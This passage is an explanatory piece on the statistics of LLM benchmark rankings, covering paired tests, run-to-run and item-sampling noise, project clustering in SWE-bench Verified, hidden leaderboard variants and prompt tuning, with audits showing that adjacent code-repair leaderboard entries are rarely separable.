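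Neuhof and Benjamini computed intervals for 15 models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU. In macroeconomics the models formed distinct groups, but in abstract algebra the intervals overlapped almost completely, so the data did not support any ranking. They then used 47 of the subjects to build a prediction interval for each model with α = 0.5, running from the 12th-smallest lower end to the 36th-smallest upper end. The guaranteed coverage was only 45%, and the intervals reached it for every model on the other ten subjects. Anyone choosing a model for a new subject would probably want a stronger guarantee, which requires wider intervals.

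A second paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), shows how much the uncertainty in a ranking depends on what counts as one observation. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with every question worded 100 ways, giving 570,000 answers per model. Treating every answer as an independent observation separated the models clearly, but the intervals overlapped when the subjects were treated as the sample, and any of three models could have been fourth. Both analyses give the same average scores. The first supports claims only about those particular answers, while the second extends to new subjects.

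### Variants that never appear on the leaderboard

All of these methods assume that the table shows every model tested. If a developer tests many versions privately and publishes only the best, no correction to the published results can account for the missing ones. If ten versions of a model were equally good and agreed on 90% of defects, publishing the best score on 40 defects would add about five points on average.

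*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous answers and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. It identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also submits models to the Arena.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The paper's main text reports that testing 20 variants in a simulation raised the best rating by about 50 points, but a summary elsewhere in it gives about 100 points for ten variants.

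In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena's operators disputed the findings. They said that their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer, and that the differences between the identical copies' ratings were within the expected noise. They also objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of spread. They estimated that the benefit was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and would disappear as new votes arrived.

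The two estimates differ mainly in the assumed spread. The best of 20 normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a spread of about 27 points. LMArena's estimate implies about 5, which is close to the sampling error from 3,000 votes alone. The larger spread is plausible if the variants differ in quality, but then much of the gain is a real improvement in the published model. LMArena is therefore probably right that luck inflates the score by much less than 50 points. Its reply about the identical copies is weaker, because a developer can benefit from expected noise by publishing the better of two results.

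New votes correct a lucky rating over time. LMArena planned to mark a model's rating as provisional until 2,000 votes had arrived after release, but only if the model had been chosen from more than ten variants tested in parallel. A benchmark with a fixed set of defects gets no new votes, so a lucky score stays. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards permanently publish every result, including those of private variants. This would be more useful for a fixed benchmark than for the Arena, because readers could then count the hidden attempts as part of the competition.

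### Tuning on the benchmark

Developers can also try many prompts on a single model and report the highest score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction called SIREN. After the search, they fix a shortlist of prompts and randomly split a separate pool of questions in half. They use one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets and the other to measure the weighted performance. They repeat this ten times and average the results. They then use a form of bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval that accounts for each question's influence on both the choice of prompts and the score.

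In tests of 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, with two methods of searching for prompts, the usual practice of reporting the winning prompt's score gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value. Part of this gap came from SIREN's weighting rather than luck. The weights depend on the exponential of each prompt's score, measured from 0 to 1, so two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average, and a developer who will use only the best prompt can reasonably expect a score above that.

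A fairer comparison for that developer is with one of the alternative methods in the experiments, which picks a single prompt on one half of each split and scores it on the other half. The usual practice gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method in all four combinations of subject and search method, and that gap is a better estimate of the overstatement. But small changes in the data can change which prompt the method picks. In a simulation with nearly tied prompts, the coverage of its 95% interval fell to 89.8%, whereas SIREN's smooth weights kept coverage between 93.7% and 96.0%. Both methods require questions that the search did not use, and splitting a set of 40 defects leaves few in each part.

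### Choosing a model without proof that it is best

A company that needs a code-repair model has to choose one, even if the leaderboard doesn't show which is best. Manski and Tetenov (2020) study the same problem for medical treatments in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*. They examine the empirical success rule, which is to choose the option with the best observed average, whether or not its lead is statistically significant. They judge the rule by regret, the expected loss from sometimes choosing the worse option.

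For two models, let δ be the true gap and s its standard error. Choosing the higher scorer picks the worse model with probability Φ(−δ/s), so

regret = δ × Φ(−δ/s)

On average, picking the top-ranked model sacrifices little repair rate when the true gap is tiny, because the two models are almost equally good, or when it is large, because the benchmark is unlikely to rank them wrongly. This average loss, or regret, is greatest for gaps in between, where it reaches 0.17 standard errors. With the 8.8-point standard error for A and B, that is 1.5 points of repair rate.

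Now suppose the company already uses B and will switch to A only if A's lead is significant in a two-sided test at the 0.05 level. If A is truly better, the company will often fail to switch. The worst-case regret is about 1.03 standard errors, or 9 points, which is six times the worst-case regret of choosing the model with the higher average. Manski and Tetenov report the same ratio when comparing the two rules. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) proves that no rule has a smaller worst-case regret than choosing the higher average when two options are tested on groups of equal size with normally distributed errors.

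A company can therefore reasonably choose A while accepting that A may not be the better model. Readers can also infer little from that choice about how strong the evidence is. As *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) points out, the empirical success rule would give everyone a treatment even if its observed benefit was only slightly above zero. When a leaderboard's publishers call a model the best, they are making a claim about the evidence, and that claim should meet a higher standard than a buyer's choice.

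The calculation includes only repair rates. If A costs more to run, or switching from B is expensive, the company needs a larger expected gain to justify choosing A. It should also plan around a corrected score. If ten models are equally good, a company loses nothing by picking the leader, but if it expects the advertised 62% of bugs to be fixed, only 50% will be fixed on average.

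## What does resampling single defects leave out?

The interval for A's lead over B is based on one attempt by each model at each defect, and it treats the 40 defects as unrelated. Using single attempts doesn't make the interval wrong, because the results already include run-to-run noise, but the interval doesn't show how much narrower it would be if each model tried every defect five times. Treating the defects as unrelated can be a bigger problem, because a model that does well on one software project tends to fix several of that project's defects. An interval that ignores this is too narrow for a claim about code in other projects.

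### Splitting the variance in two

Let aᵢ be the probability that model A fixes defect i on any one run. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single pass/fail result into two parts:

variance of one result = variance of aᵢ across defects + average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

The first part is item-sampling noise, which exists because some defects are harder than others. The second is run-to-run noise, which is largest for defects that the model fixes about half the time. If A attempts each of N defects K times, averaging shrinks only the second part:

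variance of the score = ( item part + run part / K ) / N

The same law applies to the difference between two models' scores. The item part is then the variance of aᵢ − bᵢ across defects, where bᵢ is B's probability for defect i, and the run part is the sum of both models' run-to-run variances.

Suppose the wider population contains four equally common kinds of defect, with these probabilities:

| Kind of defect | A fixes it | B fixes it | Difference (points) | Run-to-run variance of the difference |
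|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 30 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0.25 |
| Average | 65% | 45% | 20 | 0.30 |

On average, 40 defects from this population give the results of the invented comparison, with 15 that both models fix, 11 that only A fixes, 3 that only B fixes and 11 that neither fixes. Each defect's expected difference between the models is 10 points from the average of 20, so the variance between defects is 0.1², or 0.01. The total variance is again 0.31, and the remaining 0.30 comes from variation between runs. With one run per defect, the standard error is 8.8 points. With five runs it is √((0.01 + 0.30/5)/40), or 4.2 points, and with an unlimited number it would be 1.6 points.

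Suppose instead that each model gets the same result on a given item in every run, so that each probability is either 0% or 100%. The item part is then 0.31, the run part is zero, and the standard error stays at 8.8 points however many times the researcher repeats the runs. Both populations fit the same table of 40 results, so the researcher can only distinguish them by repeating runs.

The item part is so small in the first population because the comparison is paired. Model A's own score has an item part of 0.0875 and a run part of 0.14, so difficulty accounts for more than a third of its variance. The same kinds of defect are hard for model B, so nearly all of that shared difficulty cancels out of the gap between their scores. Run-to-run noise doesn't cancel, because it is independent between the two models.

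For a single score, Miller considers a case where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the run part of the variance. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a model answers true/false questions with evenly spread probabilities, setting the temperature to zero rounds every probability to 0 or 1. The run part falls from 1/6 to zero, but the item part rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, and extra runs can no longer reduce it.

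### Bootstrapping the averages

With repeated runs on each defect, the bootstrap resamples the defects' average scores, as Li and colleagues do. If A fixes a defect on four of five runs and B fixes it on two, the defect's entry is the difference between their averages, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Matching A's first run with B's first run has no benefit because the runs are independent. The averages can fall between 0 and 1, so the sign-flip test replaces McNemar's test, which requires pass-or-fail results.

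Resampling the runs as well, by first drawing a defect and then drawing five of its runs with replacement, counts the run-to-run noise twice. Each defect's average over five runs already differs from its true probability by chance, and the second draw adds more of the same noise. With the four kinds of defect above, the standard error would be about 5.4 points instead of 4.2.

A similar trap awaits anyone who wants to estimate the item part by itself, for instance to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. The variance of the defect averages is too large, because it includes what is left of the run part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, subtracts it:

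item part = variance of the defect averages − run part / K

In the example with five runs, the defect averages have a variance of 0.07, seven times the item part of 0.01. Wang tested the correction on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with five answers per problem. Without the correction, the estimate of the item part was typically wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems, because adding problems can't remove an error that affects each of them in the same direction.

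### The noise in more than 100,000 model pairs

To find out how large these parts are in practice, Wang, a researcher at Meta, gathered millions of results for individual questions and compared every pair of models on each benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in all. For each pair, Wang measured the total noise in the score gap and, where a model had answered each question several times, the two parts separately.

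With one answer per question, most benchmarks follow a simple rule for models with similar scores:

standard error of the gap ≈ standard error of one score = √( p(1 − p) / N )

The rule gives a quick way to judge whether two scores differ significantly when a leaderboard doesn't publish discordant counts, because the smallest significant gap is roughly the 95% margin on one score. On SWE-bench Verified, this is about four percentage points for models that fix between half and four fifths of the defects. An unpaired comparison would need a gap about 1.4 times as large.

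Wang derives the rule from a model of question difficulty. Suppose two equally good models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly. The item part of the gap is then zero, and the run part is the average of 2u(1 − u). If u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0 or 1, this average is p(1 − p). The distribution fits the measured success rates well. The rule also holds in some cases where the item part is larger than the run part, which this argument doesn't explain.

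The rule is only approximate. For A and B, whose average repair rate is 55%, it gives 7.9 points instead of 8.8. For gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, it gives 0.38 points, compared with 0.23 from their 544 discordant items. The noise is probably lower on HellaSwag because scores usually come from the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed continuations, with no random choice of words. Wang lists other exceptions, including models that score near the guessing rate on multiple-choice questions, where the noise is higher than the rule predicts. The rule is unnecessary when the discordant counts are available.

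Wang also finds that the run part of a gap is usually larger than the item part. Pairing and averaging therefore work well together. The figures for HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, illustrate this for models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
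| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers the required gap from 11 points to 8, because pairing removes only the shared difficulty and averaging removes only the run-to-run noise. Doing both lowers it to 2 to 4 points.

In a second example, from SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model. One scored higher at every step of training. An unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish the runs. A paired bootstrap with one attempt per defect put its lead at 1.7 standard errors, a p-value of about 0.09. When Wang averaged each defect's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model), the lead rose to 3.5 standard errors, a p-value of about 0.0005.

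That jump is about what the variance formula predicts. The item part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the run part, so averaging five results should multiply the z-score by

√( (1 + 1/36) / (1/5 + 1/36) ) = 2.1

and 1.7 × 2.1 is 3.6. The five checkpoints are not repeated runs of one model, though. Averaging them is a fair way to compare two training methods, but it doesn't measure the checkpoint that a company finally releases.

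With enough runs, almost any consistent difference becomes significant. Wang imagines two models, one that answers each true/false question correctly 60% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Enough runs would make this difference significant, yet both models would score 100% if they answered each question many times and submitted the more common answer.

### How much coding agents vary

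Chance can affect a code-repair agent's result at many points, since the agent may take dozens of steps before submitting a patch. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect by running three models in two scaffolds on all 500 defects of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten times at temperature zero, for 60,000 attempts in total. The table gives some of the results.

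| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean repair rate | Standard deviation (points) | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% to 65.0% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% to 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% to 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% to 25.2% |

Across all twelve combinations, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A developer could easily report a two-point improvement after running an unchanged system twice.

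Setting the temperature to zero did not stop the variation. The model should then always pick the most probable next word, but small rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and what else it is processing, can change which word that is. On one Django defect, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with "Let me search", searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. The other continued with "Let me check", searched the whole directory and fixed the defect. The lower temperature also lowered DeepSWE-preview's repair rate by 11 percentage points in one scaffold, which supports Miller's advice to leave the setting alone.

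Results on individual defects vary far more between runs than the totals do. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold fixed 34.4% of the defects on an average run. It would fix 52.9% at least once in five runs but only 15.5% on all five, so for more than a third of the defects the outcome depended on the run. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make whole applications more efficient, found the same contrast among eight newer systems. An agent's reward on a single task varied by 7 to 13 points between runs on average, while the benchmark scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points. The systems ranked first, second and last stayed the same over three rounds, and elsewhere only neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

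### Error bars from repeated runs are too short

Some researchers run a system several times and report the standard deviation of its scores as the error bar. This measures only the variation between runs, because every run uses the same defects. A system that wrote the same patches on every run would have an error bar of zero, even on a benchmark of ten defects.

For Devstral-2, a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs gives a 95% margin of about ±2.2 points on one run, whereas the usual formula for 500 defects gives ±4.2. Averaging ten runs reduces the margin from run-to-run noise to ±0.7 points, but the margin for the repair rate on similar defects is still about ±3.7. Reporting ±0.7 as the uncertainty in the model's general ability would understate it by a factor of five.

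The problem is worse on a small benchmark. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) presents a repair system that writes tests to reproduce each bug, and ran it five times on 50 defects from SWE-bench Pro. The system repaired 54.0% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, or one defect, and the paper describes its effectiveness as stable. But the standard error of that average is nearly 7 points once it includes the uncertainty from the choice of defects. The system's 55.1% repair rate on the full benchmark is more reassuring than the five runs.

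Wang makes the same criticism of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, because its confidence intervals covered only run-to-run noise. In an extreme case, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested each system 52 times on one coding task. The results describe each system's consistency on that task in great detail but give no information about how it would do on another.

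The same limit applies to calculations of how many runs a comparison needs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation in their data (1.5 points), detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. These numbers are right for a claim about the 500 defects in the benchmark, but the number of runs needed for a claim about similar defects also depends on how much item-sampling noise remains after pairing. If the item part of the standard error is a sixth of the run part, as between Wang's two training runs, nine runs give 72% power to detect a two-point improvement. If it is half, which is towards the top of the usual range on MATH-500, nine runs give about 35%, and no number of runs would raise the power above 47%, so the team would need more defects.

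### Memory limits and other conditions

Repeated runs also fail to average out the effects of anything that stays the same from run to run, such as the computer on which the agent works. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a post from Anthropic, Segato (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. The levels ranged from a strict limit, where the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded its specified memory, to no limit.

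The success rate was 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the strict one (p < 0.01), a larger gap than the lead of many top-ranked models. Failures of the computing environment fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. The drop to 2.1% hardly affected the score, apparently because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the specified resources and no limit, the score rose by nearly 4 points while failures fell by only 1.6, so the extra memory must have helped agents solve tasks. On one statistical task, some models first installed a large set of standard data-science packages. The installation worked with generous memory and crashed without it, whereas a model that wrote the mathematics from scratch could succeed either way.

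Giving two models the same machine makes a comparison fairer, but the result still depends on the machine's resource limits, because tight limits favour models that write efficient code and loose ones favour models that use resource-intensive tools.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Over ten attempts at each of 227 defects, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. If those attempts varied as much as typical runs in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard error of this difference would be roughly 0.7 to 1 point, so this result alone is fairly weak evidence of an effect on SWE-bench. The Terminal-Bench result and the steady rise in the score as memory increased make it more convincing.

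Segato recommends being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators documented and matched their computing set-ups. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used the post's method to set limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

### Defects from the same project

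SWE-bench Verified has 500 defects from only 12 projects. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that nearly half of the defects come from the web framework Django, and more than 80% from the five projects with the most defects. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a study of whether coding agents follow projects' own rules, lists 231 defects from Django, 75 from SymPy, 44 from Sphinx, 34 from Matplotlib, 22 each from Astropy and xarray, 19 from pytest, 10 from Pylint, 8 from Requests, 2 from seaborn and 1 from Flask. The remaining 32 come from scikit-learn.

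Statisticians call such a group of related items a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the correlation between a model's results on two defects from the same cluster. It is also the share of the variance that lies between clusters. If ρ is zero, a second Django defect is as informative as a defect from a new project. If ρ is 1, the model fixes all of a project's defects or none, so a second defect from that project adds no information.

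Suppose each project contributes m defects and each result has variance σ². The sum of a project's results contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Its variance is therefore mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mσ² for independent results. The ratio of the two is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of defects by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent defects. For 40 defects, ten from each of four projects, a ρ of 0.037 gives a design effect of 1.33, so the 40 defects provide as much information as about 30 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which increases it by 15%. If the differences between A and B had this correlation, the interval for A's lead would widen from 2.7–37.3 points to about 0–40 and would barely exclude zero.

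Even a small correlation matters when clusters are large. When projects differ in size, m is the average size of the project that a randomly chosen defect comes from. In SWE-bench Verified this average is 129, because so many of the defects come from Django. With a ρ of 0.034, the design effect is about 5.4, so the 500 defects give about as much information as 93 independent ones. The margin on a score of 50% would grow from ±4.4 points to about ±10. This wider margin applies to claims about Python projects in general, assuming that these 12 are a random sample of them. It doesn't apply to the gap between two models, because projects that are hard for one model are usually hard for another.

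### Clustered standard errors with few clusters

Researchers don't have to assume a value of ρ. They can estimate the effect of clustering directly from the results with a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends whenever a benchmark's questions come in groups. For the gap between two models, the calculation subtracts the average difference from each defect's difference, adds up what remains within each project, and combines the project totals:

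clustered standard error = √( sum over projects of (project total)² ) / N

Differences within a project tend to cancel in the project's total if they are unrelated, but add up to a large total if they point in the same direction. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for single scores on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage.

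Those benchmarks have hundreds of clusters. With a handful, the estimate is erratic. Suppose the 40 defects in the invented comparison come from four projects with ten defects each, so that A's overall lead of eight defects averages two per project. An 11–3 split could produce any of these results:

| A's lead in each project (defects) | Clustered standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
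| 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3.5 |
| 5, 3, 0, 0 | 10.6 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 17.3 |

The ordinary paired standard error is 8.8 points in every row. If the projects had no effect, A's lead in each project would still vary by about 1.8 defects, so either of the middle rows could easily arise by chance. The first row implies that A's lead has no uncertainty, which can't be right after only 40 attempts. The formula estimates the variation between projects from four numbers, and on average its estimate is too low.

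The cluster bootstrap has the same weakness. It draws whole projects with replacement and includes every defect in each one. With four projects, only 35 different resamples are possible, however many are drawn. On SWE-bench Verified, about 35% of resamples would contain no Django defects, and others would contain all 231 of them two or three times. With one project, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. Corrections for small numbers of clusters help somewhat, but they also rely on the few projects in the sample to estimate the variation between projects.

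### Counting sources as well as problems

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, November 2026) avoids this difficulty by estimating the correlation from other results. Qiu asked how much precision a team loses when it draws a fixed number of problems from fewer sources, and whether earlier data can predict the loss.

The usual interval, which assumes independent problems, can be much too narrow when problems share a template. GSM-Symbolic generates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as the numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 of these problems and measured how much one model's score varied between sets. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the score on the whole pool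 99% of the time with 100 templates but 51% of the time with ten. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so a model that solved one version could usually solve the others.

Projects matter much less than templates. Across 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the median share of the variance that lay between projects was 0.034. Part of the contrast comes from the design. Each submission attempted each defect once, so run-to-run noise inflates the total variance and makes the projects' share look smaller, whereas Qiu averaged 16 attempts per problem on GSM-Symbolic. Qiu then drew sets of 40 defects from different numbers of projects, with these results:

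| How Qiu drew the 40 defects | Standard deviation, relative to 40 random defects | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 from each of 8 projects | 0.96 | 91% |
| 10 from each of 4 projects | 1.10 | 82% |
| 20 from each of 2 projects | 1.25 | 53% |
| 40 from 1 project | 1.16 | 0% |

Drawing 40 defects at random gave a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Drawing 40 from two projects gave 9.0, about the same precision as 26 random defects. Drawing from eight projects gave a smaller standard deviation than drawing at random, because only ten projects have at least five defects, and taking the same number from nearly all of them produces a more balanced set. Only Django, SymPy and Sphinx have enough defects to supply all 40 from one project, and 40 is most of Sphinx's total.

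The design effect predicted these losses well after Qiu adjusted it for the small number of projects. Ten earlier submissions were enough to predict the typical loss for the other 119 to within 3%, as long as the set covered at least two projects. Three submissions did nearly as well. When Qiu multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the unadjusted design effect, its coverage returned to 94–95% on the concentrated sets. This held even for a single project, where the cluster bootstrap failed completely. A team with 40 defects can do the same, since results for each defect in SWE-bench Verified are public.

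Qiu's coverage figures apply to a submission's score on all 500 defects, not to its score on projects outside the benchmark. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 for most submissions, so the typical value may be wrong for a particular system. The study covers only single scores, but the median correlation fell to 0.012 when Qiu removed the effect of difficulty, which suggests that clustering usually affects the gap between two scores less than it affects a single score.

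### When clustering changes a ranking

Kotawala directly measured the effect of clustering on the gaps between models, treating the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro as clusters of about 859 questions each. Across the nine pairs of neighbours among the top ten models, the median intra-cluster correlation of the score differences was only 0.001, and the median design effect was 1.9. But two pairs had much larger design effects, and accounting for clustering raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

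The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 questions would have been enough to detect if the questions were independent. But the gap comes mainly from particular subjects. The differences between the two models had a within-subject correlation of 0.036, which gives a design effect of 31.5 and raises the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the 12,032 available. For the fifth and sixth models, which were 1.9 points apart, clustering raises the requirement from 5,786 questions to 39,009. Treating every question as independent gives their gap a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁵. Dividing the z-score by the square root of this pair's design effect raises the p-value to about 0.12.

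Because there are only fourteen clusters, Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times. Five pairs were unresolved in 45% of the resamples and six in 55%. Only one resample gave the original count of four. The number of unresolved pairs depends more on how the questions are grouped. Random groups left four pairs unresolved, splitting each subject in half left five, and grouping the questions by difficulty left all nine.

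The last of these figures deserves little weight. Kotawala measured difficulty by the ten models' own success rates, and two models of different ability will differ more at some difficulty levels than at others. A design effect fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so a good fit does not show that the groups are a source of sampling error. Qiu warns about this with an example from MATH-500, which has no templates or projects. Grouping its problems by subject and level gave a correlation of 0.40, and the design effect fitted the results fairly well. But when Qiu kept the mix of subjects and levels the same in every draw, the ordinary interval had 99% coverage and needed no correction.

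Whether to treat the subjects or projects in a benchmark as a sample depends on the claim. MMLU-Pro covers 14 chosen subjects, and a repeat of the benchmark would use the same 14. For a claim about those subjects in those proportions, the ordinary paired interval is adequate, and the fifth model does lead the sixth. For a claim about knowledge in general, the subjects are a small sample, and the lead is doubtful. Likewise, a company that maintains a Django site can learn a lot from the 231 Django defects in SWE-bench Verified, but for a company with its own private code, the benchmark provides evidence from only 12 projects. A team that is still choosing its 40 defects can avoid most of the problem by taking two from each of 20 projects. At a correlation of 0.037, this would increase the standard error by less than 2%.

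## What happens when code-repair leaderboards are tested this way?

The maintainers of SWE-bench publish each leaderboard entry's results defect by defect, so anyone can count the discordant defects between two entries without running a model. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used these results to test whether the published rankings are statistically supported. Their audit covers 254 entries, each a model together with its scaffold, from four SWE-bench leaderboards as they stood on 30 July 2026. It counts a missing result as a failure, as the leaderboard score does.

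### Neighbours in the ranking

Liu and colleagues sorted the entries by repair rate and applied the exact McNemar test to each adjacent pair. They call a pair separable if the p-value is below 0.05. Besides Verified, they tested Lite, which is smaller; Multimodal, whose bug reports include images; and the full SWE-bench, known as the Test split.

| Leaderboard | Defects | Entries compared | Spread of scores (points) | Separable neighbours |
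|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | top 30 | 8.8 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | top 30 | 21.1 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | all 12 usable | 18.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | all 24 | 52.4 | 14 of 23 |

The two leading entries on Verified each fixed 396 of the 500 defects. They disagreed on 36, with each fixing 18 that the other missed. Across the 29 pairs of adjacent entries, the median gap was one defect, and the median number of defects on which a pair disagreed was 61. With 61 disagreements, the split must be at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17, to reach significance. No pair came close, and the smallest of the 29 p-values was 0.545. No pair of entries two to five places apart differed significantly either.

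This result mostly reflects how close together the leaderboard's scores are. Thirty entries fall within a range of 44 defects, so neighbours differ by 1.5 defects on average, which is too few for any test on 500 defects to separate them.

The Test split does better mainly because its entries are further apart. Their scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, and the median gap between neighbours is 42 defects. The larger number of defects would not have been enough by itself. If neighbours on the Test split were only 0.2 points apart, as on Verified, and disagreed on the same share of defects, they would differ by about five defects out of 280 discordant ones, but would need a lead of more than 30 for the difference to be significant.

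### Three tiers or two

The top thirty entries on Verified form 435 pairs, and 194 of these differ significantly at the 0.05 level. If all thirty entries were equally good, the tests would produce at most about 22 false positives on average, so many of the differences must be real. After Holm's correction for 435 comparisons, 41 pairs remain significant. The benchmark therefore separates some of the top thirty entries, but never two that are adjacent in the ranking.

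Liu and colleagues turn these tests into tiers with a simple rule. The top entry leads the first tier. Going down the list, each entry joins the current tier if the test cannot separate it from that tier's leader. Otherwise it starts a new tier and becomes its leader. Without correction, the rule gives three tiers:

| Tier | Defects fixed | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 to 396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362 to 378 | 12 |
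| 3 | 352 to 359 | 10 |

With Holm-adjusted p-values, the entries fall into only two groups, of 19 and 11. The highest-ranked entry that differs significantly from the leader after the correction is the twentieth, which fixed 34 fewer defects.

The eighth entry fixed 382 defects and the ninth fixed 378, which is not a statistically significant difference. They are in different tiers because the ninth is significantly behind the leader, which fixed 18 more defects than it did, and the eighth is not. A tier boundary is therefore not evidence of a jump in ability. Entries in the same tier can't be assumed equal either, because Liu and colleagues set no margin for an equivalence test. An MCB set would show which entries could be the best, and would probably contain between 8 and 19 of them. It would be corrected for the 29 rivals to each candidate, which is stricter than the uncorrected tests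 but less strict than a correction for all 435 pairs.

### The leaders fix the same defects

Defects that every entry fixes, or that none fixes, can't affect the ranking. The number of defects that can affect it falls quickly as the comparison narrows to the leaders:

| Entries on Verified | Fixed by all | Fixed by none | Remaining defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 134 | – | – | 468 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
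| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |

Difficulty explains much of this agreement. Before any of these systems existed, programmers had estimated how long each defect would take a person to fix. They expected 49% of the 285 defects fixed by all of the top ten systems to take under 15 minutes, and none to take more than four hours. They expected 14% of the 51 defects fixed by none of the ten to take under 15 minutes, and 33% to take more than an hour. Some of the 51 may also have faulty tests.

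Statistics calculated over the whole leaderboard hide the problem. Liu and colleagues fitted an item response model to all 134 entries and found that the defects on which the top ten agree separate strong entries from weak ones better, on average, than the other 164 defects do. A benchmark maker who selected defects by that measure would keep many that no longer help to rank the top ten.

To measure the overlap between two entries, Liu and colleagues use a nesting coefficient:

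nesting = defects that both entries fix / defects that the weaker entry fixes

If the two entries' successes were unrelated, this overlap would on average equal the stronger entry's repair rate. Among the 16 entries that fixed at least 370 defects, the median overlap is 0.935, compared with 0.774 if successes were unrelated. Overlap is also above the unrelated level in weaker groups, such as entries that fixed 100 to 199 defects, where the figures are 0.712 and 0.370.

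This nesting only partly explains why the benchmark fails to rank the leaders, although Liu and colleagues blame it for the failure. Overlap makes a paired comparison more precise. If a stronger entry fixed every defect that a weaker one did, a lead of just six defects would be significant. The top entries are hard to rank because their remaining disagreements split almost evenly, as in the leaders' 18–18 split.

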